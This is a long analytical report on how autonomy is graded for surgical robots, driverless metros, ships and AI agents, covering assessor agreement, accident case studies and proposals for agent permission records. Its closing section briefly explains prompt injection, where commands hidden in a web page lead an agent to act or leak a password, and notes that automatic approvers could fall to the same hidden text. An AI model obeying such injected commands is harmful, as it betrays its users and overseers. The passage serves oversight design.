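Definitions can also change when other researchers summarise them. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (Petrella and Rizzo, 2026) restates Lee and colleagues' scale under its original name. In the original, a Level 3 robot proposes plans for the surgeon to select or revise. In the summary, it "performs entire tasks autonomously" while the surgeon oversees it, with no mention of who plans.

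Petrella and Rizzo's summary changes what the scale measures. In their version, a robot performs subtasks at Level 2, entire tasks at Level 3 and complete procedures at Level 4, so the grade depends on how much of the operation the robot performs. Lee and colleagues' original scale allows a Level 2 robot to perform a complete task as long as the surgeon supplies the plan. The prostate robot AquaBeam is therefore at Level 2 on the original scale but would be at Level 3 under the summary.

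The summary also misdescribes the robots. Petrella and Rizzo say that the 6% at Level 3 can perform tasks such as suturing, but none of the three robots sutures. They also say that nobody has reported a clinical investigation of autonomous surgical AI in people, but all three robots had clinical data.

*Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI* (Prat, Francos and colleagues, 2026) keeps the requirement that a Level 3 robot propose plans, but gives "bone drilling" as an example of Level 2. The example fits that requirement if the surgeon supplies all the parameters, but a reader could easily conclude that TSolution One is also Level 2.

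Applying four published versions of Level 3 to TSolution One gives different results:

| Version | What a Level 3 robot must do | Does TSolution One qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Propose plans for the patient, and update them during surgery | Only if the cutting path counts as the plan, and if the assessor overlooks the updating |
| Nagy and Haidegger | React to unexpected events or ask the surgeon to take over | Probably not, since the surgeon has to watch for problems and stop it |
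| Rivero-Moreno and colleagues | Understand the surgical setting and alter the plan as it works | No, on their own description of the robot |
| Petrella and Rizzo | Perform an entire task under supervision | Yes |

Rivero-Moreno and colleagues nevertheless put the robot at Level 3. So two assessors can give the same grade for incompatible reasons, and they might disagree about the next robot.

### One assessor or two

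In Lee and colleagues' review, one researcher screened the records, read the reports and identified the robots. The review does not mention a second person grading the robots independently, so readers cannot tell from it how often another assessor would have given a different grade.

Vasey, Lippert and colleagues (2022), in *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery*, used a stronger method to review 129 studies of machine learning for use during robotic surgery and grade each application on Yang and colleagues' scale. At least two reviewers extracted the data independently, and a third settled their disagreements. For studies found when the search was updated, one reviewer extracted the data and another checked it, which is less independent because the checker can see the first answer.

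The review put 97 applications at Level 1, 30 at Level 2 and two at Level 3. One of those two planned how to steer a flexible needle through an artificial liver, and the other planned a probe's path for brain surgery. The review put 16 of the 18 applications for planning or navigation at Level 1 or 2, so planning software was not enough for Level 3, although it was the main reason for TSolution One's grade in Lee and colleagues' review.

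Vasey and colleagues publish the final grades but not how often the first two reviewers disagreed and needed a third, which would have shown how reliable the scale is. Settling disagreements gives each application a single grade, but another team might settle them differently.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two assessors choose the same grade. This can be misleading when most machines have the same grade, because assessors who guessed would often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

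κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two assessors sort 100 robots into "Level 1" and "higher". They agree that 70 are at Level 1 and 20 are higher. They disagree about the other ten, and each assessor puts five of those at Level 1. Observed agreement is 0.90. Each assessor put 75 robots at Level 1, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.73. *Reliability of patient-reported complications following hip or knee arthroplasty procedures* sets out the usual bands, in which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything above that is "almost perfect".

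Now suppose the assessors agree that 90 robots are Level 1, agree on none at a higher level, and again split the other ten evenly. They still agree 90% of the time, but chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is about −0.05. The low score is a useful warning, because the assessors never agreed that any particular robot was above Level 1.

Some researchers prefer a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, when most ratings are the same, as in *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*. In the second example, AC1 would be about 0.89. Surgical robots' grades are also skewed, with 86% of the robots in Lee and colleagues' review at Level 1. A study of agreement on their grades should publish the full table of both assessors' grades, so that readers don't have to rely on one statistic.

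No published study seems to measure how consistently independent assessors grade the autonomy of robots, drones or ships. The nearest evidence comes from related tasks. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a survey of how much autonomy software developers would accept from AI, two researchers independently sorted 67 participants' answers on a five-level scale, with a kappa of 0.94.

This shows that people can apply an autonomy scale consistently to written answers, but a machine may be harder to grade than a stated preference. The survey also used a weighted kappa, which counts a one-level difference only a sixteenth as much as a four-level difference. The score could therefore be high despite many one-level disagreements, like the one over bone milling. Some answers also received in-between labels such as "L2–L3".

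*Toward RAPS* (2024) introduces a questionnaire on how autonomous a robot seems and reports a reliability of 0.928. That figure measures how consistent the answers are across the questions, so two people could each answer consistently and still disagree about the robot.

### What makes agreement easier or harder

Assessors agree more easily when they choose from a closed list with written boundaries. For *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, two researchers independently sorted 1,482 device listings into five categories by what the AI does. They agreed on 1,427, or 96.3%, with a kappa of 0.94. The instructions covered likely overlaps. For example, software that analyses a scan but mainly produces an alert belongs under decision support. Although the researchers were not grading autonomy, their task was similar to recording who performs each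 function on a fixed list.

Assessors can also agree more easily when a grade depends on something they can see. Two inspectors can easily check whether a metro train has staff on board, but they could find it much harder to agree on whether someone is "supervising" a machine. That word covered three levels for Gumbs and colleagues and any level for Lee and colleagues. IMO's reviewers had similar trouble with ships, as some assumed that a Degree Four ship had a remote supervisor and others did not.

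When a system is graded by its most autonomous capability, the grade depends on which features the assessor knows about. Someone who overlooked Senhance's automatic camera control might put the robot at Level 1 instead of Level 2. Even a careful assessor may have incomplete documents. Lee and colleagues found three robots whose makers advertised machine learning or AI that did not appear in the FDA summaries. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* reviewed 43 studies of health software and could assign a level of autonomy in only 24.

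Multi-axis frameworks do not escape the problem, since assessors who agree on every ALFUS score may still choose different weights.

### A study that would settle the matter

Surgeons have already tested other classifications this way. *Classification and stratification in pilonidal sinus disease* describes a test in which two specialists, two general surgeons and two trainees classified 90 patients with this skin condition from photographs and case histories. Each pair agreed on 70% to 72% of patients, but all six agreed on only 38%. The specialists were hardly more consistent than the trainees, which suggests that experience alone does not make up for unclear categories.

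A similar study of surgical robots could ask two surgeons, two engineers and two regulators to grade the same machines independently, using the same documents. Because so few cleared robots are above Level 1, the study would need to include research prototypes. Each assessor would give every robot an overall grade and record who generates the plan, selects it, executes it and monitors the result. Some assessors could work from the original definitions and others from a published summary, to measure how much using the summary changes the grades.

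The results should include agreement for each grade. In *Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters*, two clinicians graded the severity of 65 complications with an overall kappa of 0.75. Kappa was 1.0 for the lowest grade and 0.93 for the highest, but only 0.41 and 0.48 for two neighbouring grades near the top. An autonomy scale with the same pattern would be a poor basis for a rule that starts at Level 4.

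If the assessors agreed about the four functions but not the overall grade, the problem would be the scale, and a regulator could use the function record instead. If they also disagreed about the functions, a new scale would not help until manufacturers described their robots more clearly.

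## Safety and service after autonomy increased

A city that converts a metro from GoA2 to GoA4 usually replaces the trains and signalling around the same time. If service then improves, the new equipment may be the main reason. Metros have far more experience of the top grade than ships or hospitals do, but even their records rarely show the effect of removing the driver alone.

### Most automated metros have no "before"

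At the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one GoA4 metro line, compared with 13 in 2000, according to UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025). These lines had a total length of 2,279 km and made up 14% of the world's metro lines and 11% of total metro length. Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* reports 1,686 km for the same year, citing a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger. The two counts probably define a metro differently.

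Both are now out of date because China has built so much since. By 30 June 2026, it had 71 fully automated urban rail lines in 25 cities, totalling 2,074 km, of which 1,925 km ran at GoA4, according to the China Association of Metros' bulletin *2026年上半年中国内地城轨交通线路概况* (2026). The association's annual report, *城市轨道交通2025年度统计和分析报告* (2026), implies that China had only eight such lines at the end of 2020, with about 167 km of track. The world total is probably close to 3,000 km now.

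This growth shows what cities want to buy, but it is little evidence of whether automation improves a metro. All 499 km of fully automated line that China opened in 2025 were new lines or new sections, so they have no earlier record for comparison. Comparing them with older lines would also be unfair, because a new line has new track, stations and trains. Automated lines are also shorter, averaging about 20 km in 2023, compared with nearly 25 km for all metro lines.

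### What converted lines can show

Converted lines can be compared with their own performance before automation, but several things change at once. International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025* explains that a city converting a line has to upgrade the signalling, replace or heavily modify the trains, and fit protection between the platforms and the track. UITP thought the investment could pay for itself within a decade if the old equipment was due for replacement anyway. Conversions therefore tend to happen when a line would have improved without them.

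Two well-known European conversions and one renewal illustrate the problem:

| Line | Change of grade | What else changed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Line 1, 2011–2012 | GoA2 to GoA4 | Trains, signalling, platform doors | Shortest interval between trains cut from 105 to 85 seconds |
| Nuremberg U2, completed in 2010 | Trains with drivers to GoA4 | Trains, signalling, sensors to detect people on the track | Shortest interval cut from 200 to 100 seconds |
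| Paris Line 14, completed in 2024 | None (GoA4 throughout) | Trains, control system, a major extension | Peak-hour service target of 99.5% exceeded every month since |

On Paris Line 1, the shorter interval would allow about 42 trains an hour instead of 34. But much of this gain may come from the new signalling, which a city can also buy for trains with drivers. UITP (2020) found that 72% of the world's automated metro track used communications-based train control, so in international comparisons, too, the effect of the grade of automation is hard to separate from that of the signalling.

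Line 14 is a useful contrast because its grade stayed the same. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by RATP Dev, a subsidiary of the line's operator, reports that daily ridership rose from 750,000 in 2023 to 820,000 in early 2026. The line nearly doubled in length, yet the trains used almost the same amount of energy. If the line had switched from drivers to driverless trains during this period, a supplier could easily have credited the switch for these results. RATP Dev does not give the line's peak-hour performance before the work, so even here the size of the improvement is unclear.

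The industry's claimed savings have the same weakness. RATP Dev reports that automated lines can provide the same capacity with 5% to 10% fewer vehicles, and quotes a Siemens Mobility sales director who puts the energy savings at 15% to 20%. Both companies sell automated metros or services for them. Some of the fleet saving is plausible because, as Klemenz and Norrenbrock point out, a driver's cab takes up space that passengers could use. They also expect cities that convert lines to retrain many drivers for other work, in which case payroll would fall more slowly than the number of drivers.

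Injuries are even harder to compare, because serious metro accidents are rare. Suppose a line had one serious accident every ten years on average. Even if conversion made no difference to safety, the line would have about a 61% chance of going the next five years without one. Five accident-free years would therefore be very little evidence that conversion had made the line safer.

Operators' archives may already contain the data for a better comparison. Trains with and without drivers shared Paris Line 1 for about a year, using the same tunnels and platform doors. In Nuremberg, driverless U3 trains shared part of their route with U2 trains that still had drivers. Comparing records of delays, door incidents and emergency stops for the two kinds of train during those periods would keep most of the surroundings constant, although the driverless trains were newer.

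### Platform doors and the grade are separate choices

Platform doors prevent people from falling or jumping onto the track whether or not the train has a driver. Singapore fitted them between 2009 and 2012 to the above-ground stations of its main metro network, where the trains had drivers.

The city's smaller light rail lines are driverless but have no such doors. The acting transport minister, Jeffrey Siow, says in *Safety Measures on Train Platforms Following Fatal Incident at Segar LRT Station* (Singapore Ministry of Transport, 2026) that the stations are too small for them. The stations have fixed barriers with gaps instead. In 2023, the operator of the Bukit Panjang line added technology to raise an alert when somebody goes past the barriers. On 18 May 2026, a man fell onto the track in front of an oncoming train at the line's Segar station and died.

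The investigation was still open in July, so it is too early to say whether the alert worked or whether anything could have stopped the train in time. But a passenger in Singapore could be better protected at the platform edge on the line with the lower grade. Siow has asked the transport authority and the operators to reconsider doors that staff open by hand and rope barriers, neither of which would change the line's grade.

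RATP Dev quotes Eric Peissel, of the engineering firm WSP, who recommends GoA3 as an "interesting step" for old lines because it avoids the high cost of platform screen doors. This may be good financial advice, but with no driver watching the track, a city without the doors would have to rely on detectors or some other protection. Its platforms could become more dangerous when the line moves to a higher grade.

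### Yokohama: an unattended train runs the wrong way

On the evening of 1 June 2019, an unattended train left Shin-Sugita, a terminus of Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line, in the wrong direction. It reached 25 km/h in eight seconds and hit the end-of-track buffer stop, which could absorb an impact at up to 10 km/h. Of the 25 passengers, 17 were injured, 12 seriously.

The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) traced the accident to a cable that told the motors to run outbound, away from Shin-Sugita. It had rubbed against a steel edge until it broke. The fault then stayed hidden for the rest of a round trip:

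1. The cable broke while the train was travelling outbound. The motor controller remembered the last direction it had received, so the train carried on normally.
2. At the other terminus, a second cable, which was intact, set the direction to inbound. The train returned to Shin-Sugita.
3. The control system ordered the train outbound again. The broken cable carried no signal, so the motor controller kept the inbound setting.
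4. The train reported to the station that its direction was outbound. It based this report on a different circuit, which selects the driving desk and was working correctly.
5. The train departed towards the buffer stop. Its system for detecting backward movement needed a direction signal from the cables, so it did not react.

The line had run unattended since 1994, so its grade had not changed. The investigators presumed that its earlier trains would not have moved if the same cable had broken, because their motor controllers had no memory of the direction. The board also looked at six other Japanese operators of unattended trains, all of which compared several sources of information about the direction and kept the train still if the sources did not match. The Yokohama line had no check comparing the direction ordered from the ground with the one the motors received.

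Anyone who knew the line was unattended could have inferred that no crew would be there to notice a train going backwards. On a staffed train, the board expects the crew to notice and stop. At the rate this train accelerated, a driver who braked after four seconds would probably have stopped it within about 13 metres, and the buffer was 24.5 metres away. Removing the crew therefore removed a safeguard, but the six other lines, which had the same grade, had replaced it with an automatic check.

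The missing check had more to do with how the companies worked together. The manufacturer had never designed a train for this kind of system. The operator said it had asked the manufacturer to lead the design studies. The manufacturer said the automatic driving system was so specialised that it could not understand all the functions. The two companies held 32 design review meetings but did not study what would happen if neither direction cable carried a signal.

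### Kuala Lumpur: a driver on a driverless line

On 24 May 2021, a manually driven train collided head-on with another train in a tunnel on Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya line, which normally runs without drivers.

Train 40 had two on-board units that communicated with the control centre. One failed at 6.26 pm, so staff took the passengers off and sent the train towards the depot under automatic control. The second unit failed at 8.13 pm and the train stopped, as designed, between two stations. The control centre then told a driver to drive it manually to the next station, where it could return to automatic control, but the driver set off in the opposite direction.

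Meanwhile, controllers were holding Train 81 at a station with 213 passengers on board. They released it without confirming that Train 40 was back under automatic control, according to the government inquiry's findings, which transport minister Wee Ka Siong presented and Selangor Journal reported. Mohsen (2021), in *Communication breakdown led to LRT crash, probe concludes*, adds that the driver did not report the track section numbers, which would have shown the train's location and direction. The controllers should have asked for them. Wee said conditions in the tunnel may have kept the driver from identifying the numbers.

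Accounts of the injuries differ. Free Malaysia Today's *Probe on train collision completed, AGC to decide next step, says Wee* (2022) gives 47 serious and 166 minor injuries, a total equal to the number of passengers. Mohsen reports that 64 people went to hospital, six of them to intensive care.

The inquiry found no fault with the maintenance, and Wee called the failure of both on-board units a coincidence. That explanation deserves some scepticism, because two supposedly independent units failed on the same train in less than two hours, and the public accounts do not say how the inquiry ruled out a common cause. The failures themselves only stopped the train, and the danger arose afterwards, when people had to take over a job that the system normally did.

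The line was graded as unattended, but it still depended on a driver after a breakdown, and such breakdowns were rare enough that staff had little practice at handling them. A city official who knew only the grade might have wrongly thought that driver error was no longer a risk. A record of functions and modes, like the one IMO now asks for on ships, would have had a separate entry for driving a failed train by hand. It could have required a controller to confirm the train's position and direction before releasing any other train.

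Recovery also caused trouble in Tokyo, where an earthquake derailed an automatically operated, rubber-tyred train in 2021. About ten minutes later, a controller switched the power back on to move the train to a nearby station by remote control, which caused sparks and smoke under the floor.

### Bone-milling robots in controlled trials

Unlike metro operators, surgeons can compare robotic and manual surgery in randomized trials. Several such trials tested ROBODOC, the bone-milling robot that later became TSolution One.

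The early results for hips were poor. In a German trial that Honl and colleagues published in 2003, 74 patients were due to have hip replacements with the robot and 80 by hand. The surgeons had to abandon the robot in 13 of the 74 operations (18%) and finish manually. In the 61 operations that the robot completed, it positioned the implant more accurately and left the patients' legs closer to equal length. But 11 of those 61 hips later dislocated, compared with three of the 80 manual ones. Eight patients in the robot group needed another operation for dislocation or a severe limp, and none in the manual group did.

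Leaving out the 13 abandoned operations weakens the comparison, since the two groups are no longer fully random. If anything, it probably makes the robot look better. When the surgeons operated again, they found damage to a muscle tendon beside the hip, which suggests that the trouble came from making room for the robot rather than from the way it milled the bone.

Later trials on knees went better. In 2013, Song and colleagues reported a trial of 100 patients, half of whom had surgery with the robot. None of the knees operated on with the robot was more than three degrees out of alignment, compared with 24% of those operated on manually. Surgery with the robot took about 25 minutes longer, and patients in the two groups had similar function afterwards. In 2020, Kim and colleagues published a randomized trial of 1,406 patients. After an average of 13 years, the two groups had similar pain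 and function, and their implants had lasted equally well.

The robot and the surgeon divided the work in much the same way in all three trials, so the robot's autonomy cannot explain why patients did worse with robotic than manual surgery on hips but about as well on knees. The joint, the surgical access and the surgeons' experience are more likely reasons. The trials also show that a machine can do its task more precisely without giving patients a better result.

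### Autonomous ships with crews on board

Ships have much less of a record. The Norwegian electric container ship *Yara Birkeland* began commercial voyages in 2022 with a crew on board, and its owner planned to remove the crew only after a trial period. In the same year, Japan's MEGURI 2040 programme, which the Nippon Foundation funds, sent the container ship *Suzaku* on a round trip of about 790 km from Tokyo Bay. A crew was on board, but software navigated for nearly all of the trip.

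These early voyages are good evidence that software can follow a route and avoid traffic, but only weak evidence about how ships would perform without crews, because seafarers could step in at any time and deal with a fire or a failed pump. The percentage of a voyage run autonomously is also a poor measure of safety by itself. If the crew took over for the most difficult 2% of a voyage, most of the risk might have been in that part.

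### What the grade accounts for

Some results follow directly from the grade, such as more flexible timetables and the lack of staff on board in an emergency. A city could reasonably choose GoA4 for its flexible timetables and budget for handling emergencies without staff on board.

How well GoA4 works depends more on the railway's surroundings than on the grade itself. The Dutch main-line prototype had the same grade as an unattended metro but much less protection from obstacles, so a good safety record on metros is not a reason to expect one on open track.

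A city with an old metro would do well to price new signalling, platform doors and driverless operation separately. New signalling could shorten the interval between trains, and platform doors could prevent falls, even if the drivers stayed. The city could then judge driverless operation by what it would add to those improvements and what it would cost, including the cost of keeping enough trained people to recover a failed train.

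## What these schemes offer for grading AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands. It uses the result of each action to choose the next, so a person can give it a goal without listing the steps.

Many proposals for grading agents start from the car industry's scale, and a few also draw on trains, ships, aircraft or surgical robots. The proposals use the same three approaches as the five industries: a single scale, several axes, or separate permission for each function.

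### Grading by the user's role or by control of the program

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by the part its user plays:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for particular steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
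| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Approves consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Can read the agent's logs and switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, because the same model with the same tools could work at any of these levels. In their proposed test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a user then gives more help in each round until the agent reaches a pass mark. This measures how much help the agent needs, which is close to capability, so the test does not fully separate the two. The result also depends on the pass mark. An agent that scores 85% on every task without help would be at Level 5 with a pass mark of 80% but at a lower level with one of 90%.

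In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and other ExxonMobil engineers use two scales instead. They first grade what an agent can do, then set its permission at or below that level. One of the company's agents finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It has capability level 4 but permission only for level 3, because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data. Another advises oil-field engineers and has capability level 3 but permission only for level 2, because installing the wrong equipment down a well is hard to undo.

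*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades an agent by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program just prints the model's answer. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use and when to stop, and at the top it writes and runs new code. They argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that nobody should build agents at the top level because these could override human control. They base this on a review of products and earlier research rather than on accident records. As with surgical robots, the danger also depends heavily on the task.

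Mitchell and colleagues' scale is awkward for coding agents. They define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels leaves out this qualification. Almost all coding agents write and run code, so an assessor who used only the table would put them at the top level even if a developer approved every command.

### Several axes, or one permission at a time

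In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) score an agent on its autonomy, its power to change its environment, the complexity of its goals, and the range of tasks it can do. They point out that the same model can score very differently with different tools. To score an agent's power, an assessor has to decide whether the agent's environment is simulated, physical, or reached only through human intermediaries. A company's live website is none of these, so it is unclear how to score an agent that could delete the customer database.

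*INSYTE*, by Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, makes the fullest argument from other industries against grading autonomy on a single scale. It reviews scales for trains, ships, aircraft and surgical robots, as well as ALFUS, and concludes that single scales combine properties that can vary separately. The numbers also mislead people who move between industries, because a Level 3 car needs a human ready to take over, while a ship at the third of IMO's old degrees has nobody on board to do so. *INSYTE* instead uses eight axes with six levels each, which allows 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, different profiles. It usefully scores freedom from intervention separately from freedom from oversight, since a coding agent might rarely need correction but still need constant watching.

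Other proposals set autonomy function by function. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a prototype for managing mine traffic in which each agent can suggest an action, act after approval or act automatically, and the setting can differ for each type of situation. Only reversible actions that people have authorised in advance can be automatic. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes permissions as narrow as reading particular rows of a database. An agent that delegated a task to a second agent could pass on only the permissions needed for that task, so the second could never have more authority than the first.

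### One coding agent, graded both ways

For example, an agent might fix bugs for an online shop. A developer gives it a bug report, and it plans the fix, edits the code and runs tests. After the developer approves the result, the agent deploys it, first to 5% of customers and later to everyone.

This agent would be at Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the developer mainly approves its work. Under the ExxonMobil scheme, it would probably be rated as capable of level 4 but permitted to operate at level 3. It would be at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale or one step below, depending on whether the assessor counted the limits on its code.

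The next table uses the main columns of IMO's record for autonomous ships, except the mode column. IMO states limits and fallback states for the ship as a whole, but this agent needs different ones for editing and deploying, so the table lists them separately for each function. All the entries are invented.

| Phase | Function | Who or what performs it | Who or what supervises it | Limits | Fallback |
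|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Plan the fix | Agent | Nobody, though the developer can read the plan | Bug reports from staff only | Ask the developer |
| Preparation | Edit the code | Agent | Nobody until the release | No changes to login or payment code | Discard the edits |
| Preparation | Run tests and other commands | Agent | A program that blocks forbidden commands | Isolated machine with no customer data; 30 minutes | Erase the machine |
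| Release | Approve the change | Developer | A second developer, for login or payment code | At most 400 changed lines | No release |
| Release | Deploy the change | Agent | Engineer on duty | Weekdays, 9 am to 4 pm; no database changes | Restore the previous version |
| Operation | Watch for errors and reverse a bad release | Monitoring program | Engineer on duty | Acts if the error rate doubles | Alert the engineer, who restores the previous version by hand |

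A manager can learn from the label "Level 4" that the agent works mostly alone and that someone has to be available to approve things. The function record shows what that approval covers. The developer sees the finished code but not the commands the agent ran along the way, which only a program checks. The table also shows a mistake in the plan. A second developer is assigned to check the agent's changes to login and payment code, but the agent isn't allowed to change that code. The company would have to decide which entry it meant.

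Suppose the company lets the agent release changes of fewer than 20 lines without approval. The agent could stay at Level 4, because the developer would still approve larger changes. A new row in the function record would show that the agent was now allowed to change the live shop by itself.

Neither form shows whether the supervisors actually supervise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, such as running a destructive command or reading a secret file. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to check less before approving, and only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. These are self-reports from a sample that does not represent all developers,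 but they are a good reason to distrust an entry that says only "developer approves". The shop could also record how often the developer opens a change before approving it and how often they reject one.

### What carries over from trains and ships

A closed list of functions may be easier to enforce on an agent than on a ship, because ordinary software can stand between the agent and its tools and refuse anything not on the list. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, considers this kind of enforcement essential. A policy that confines an agent to test systems is of little use if the agent can still reach the live ones. The hard part is deciding what counts as one function. A single entry such as "run a command" could cover both deleting a folder and sending a file to a stranger. The list therefore has to name effects as well as tools, and the company needs a way to block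 each forbidden effect.

Recording a system's operating limits also carries over well to AI agents. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) proposes an operational envelope for agents that help manage traffic, covering the area, the weather, permitted actions, human supervision, fallback resources and excluded cases. The envelope closely resembles IMO's record, although it draws on the car industry's standard and adds the versions of the model and tools. The Singapore government's 2026 guidance on agents similarly asks organisations to choose suitable uses and limit agents' powers at the outset, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI governance framework for agentic AI* (2026).

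A person or a system has to detect when the agent reaches a limit. Software can easily check the number of changed lines or the time of day, but not whether a change is "low-risk". IMO expects a ship's automated systems to detect when they reach their limits, but the agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which sent emails and ran commands, could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond their competence. A company with agents like these would need separate software or a person to make that check.

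For the online shop, restoring the previous version is a good fallback that engineers can rehearse before every release. Other actions have no such fallback. Zheng and colleagues count saving a change to a code repository as reversible, because the repository keeps earlier versions, but they do not count sending commands to a chemical plant as reversible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) says that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorises it. An email, for example, cannot be recalled even if a developer approved sending it.

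An agent, like a freighter in a narrow channel, may not be able to stop safely. If it stopped halfway through reorganising a shop's database, the shop might not work in either its old or its new version. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 agents and found pause or stop controls for 20. Four others ran autonomously with no documented stop option.

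Several proposals also include re-approval after changes. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it, perhaps by a faster route if the change was minor. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) similarly ties a certificate to one version of an agent and the evidence from testing it.

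### What does not carry over

Re-approval is much harder for agents than for ships because agents can change often, and the company using one may not control the changes. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues examined depend on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Nine let users choose among providers, and 20 support a common standard for connecting new tools. If users could switch ten tools on or off and choose among three models, the same agent would have 3 × 2¹⁰, or 3,072, versions, too many for anyone to test each one fully.

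A new model can also make an old approval unsafe without changing anything else in the function record. The shop's isolated machine might contain the current agent but not a more capable successor. The company could freeze the model and the list of tools until it has tested the replacements, as EASA requires for neural networks in aircraft. That would delay some improvements, and the company would have to stop developers from connecting their own tools.

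Agents also work in more open environments than trains do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists 52 possible uses in finance alone, with more expected. Agents face prompt injection too, a hazard unlike an obstacle on a railway line. Someone hides commands in a web page or document, and an agent that reads it may carry them out. Staufer and colleagues found documented weaknesses of this kind in two of five browser agents.

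Regulators of AI agents can copy aviation's numerical safety targets only to a limited extent. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that aviation proves such targets are possible for very complex systems and that AI regulation lacks them. They could be useful for ordinary errors, such as how often a coding agent breaks a working feature, but they are less informative about attacks. If one web page in a million would make an agent leak a password, the agent might almost never leak it by chance, but an attacker who found the right wording could cause the leak every time.

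Speed makes supervision difficult even without an attacker. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted more than 40 minutes. An agent that acted every ten seconds would take 240 actions in 40 minutes. Checking each one for 30 seconds would take a developer two hours, and the developer could probably have done some of the work faster by hand. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

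Experienced users of Claude Code seem to have changed how they supervise it. They let the agent proceed without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often, which makes their role closer to a metro controller's than a driver's. This kind of supervision can work well for mistakes that develop slowly, but it does not help when a single command deletes a database in a second.

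A company could have another program approve the actions. The software developer Simon Willison prefers this kind of automatic mode to constantly asking people for confirmation, because they soon click "OK" without thinking. But on the figures he discusses, the automatic mode would still have let the action through in 11% of cases. If the agent and its supervisor used similar models, the same hidden instructions might work on both, just as two frozen sensors outvoted the correct one on the Lufthansa A321. A fixed rule that blocks database deletion would be a more independent check.

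### The case for a label people can read

Supporters of a simple scale could still object that hardly anyone will read a function record. The shop's agent does only one kind of job, and its record already needs six rows. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wants company boards, regulators and insurers to have a shared vocabulary like the car industry's. He thinks many organisations would otherwise have no formal classification. A scale could also determine who has to approve an agent. Reavis suggests that a business owner could authorise an agent that asks before every action, while executives would have to accept the risk in writing for one that works with minimal supervision.

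Zheng and colleagues add that lawyers and risk managers take part in these reviews as well as engineers. If a scheme is too complicated, reviewers may apply it inconsistently or ignore it. This is a strong argument for a simple scheme in a large company that has to decide quickly which of its hundreds of agents deserve a closer look.

Lawmakers may need a label too, because a court has to decide who pays when an agent causes damage. The policy institute interface points to Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from a car's occupant to its manufacturer or software developer once the car is autonomous enough. The institute argues that responsibility for AI agents should also shift to developers at higher levels of autonomy, where users have little control. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* proposes an autonomy scale for this purpose.

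But a short label can be hard to understand. Three people who tested Wu and colleagues' survey found Feng and colleagues' five roles difficult and slow to interpret, so Wu's team replaced the roles with a plain scale from close supervision to independent work. The scale was easier to answer but gives even less information about what the agent may do.

A single label may also fail to describe a whole product. Staufer and colleagues applied Feng and colleagues' levels to current agents and found that ordinary chat could be at Level 1 while a research mode in the same product reached Levels 3 to 5. They warn that users may not realise when a request will lead to real actions. Reavis also asks how to handle a system that merits Level 3 for some actions and Level 1 for others without making the scheme unwieldy.

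One answer is to label a particular permission. The shop's agent could carry the notice "Cannot change the live shop without a developer's approval", which customers, insurers and managers could understand. The company would have to change the notice once it let the agent release small fixes by itself, even though the agent might still be at Level 4.

Liability would still be hard to assign. If the developer approves a harmful release after glancing at 400 lines of code for ten seconds, a law based on the label might treat the developer as in control, because the developer is the approver at Level 4. A court with the function record and the approval logs could ask whether the company had given the developer enough time and information to catch the error.
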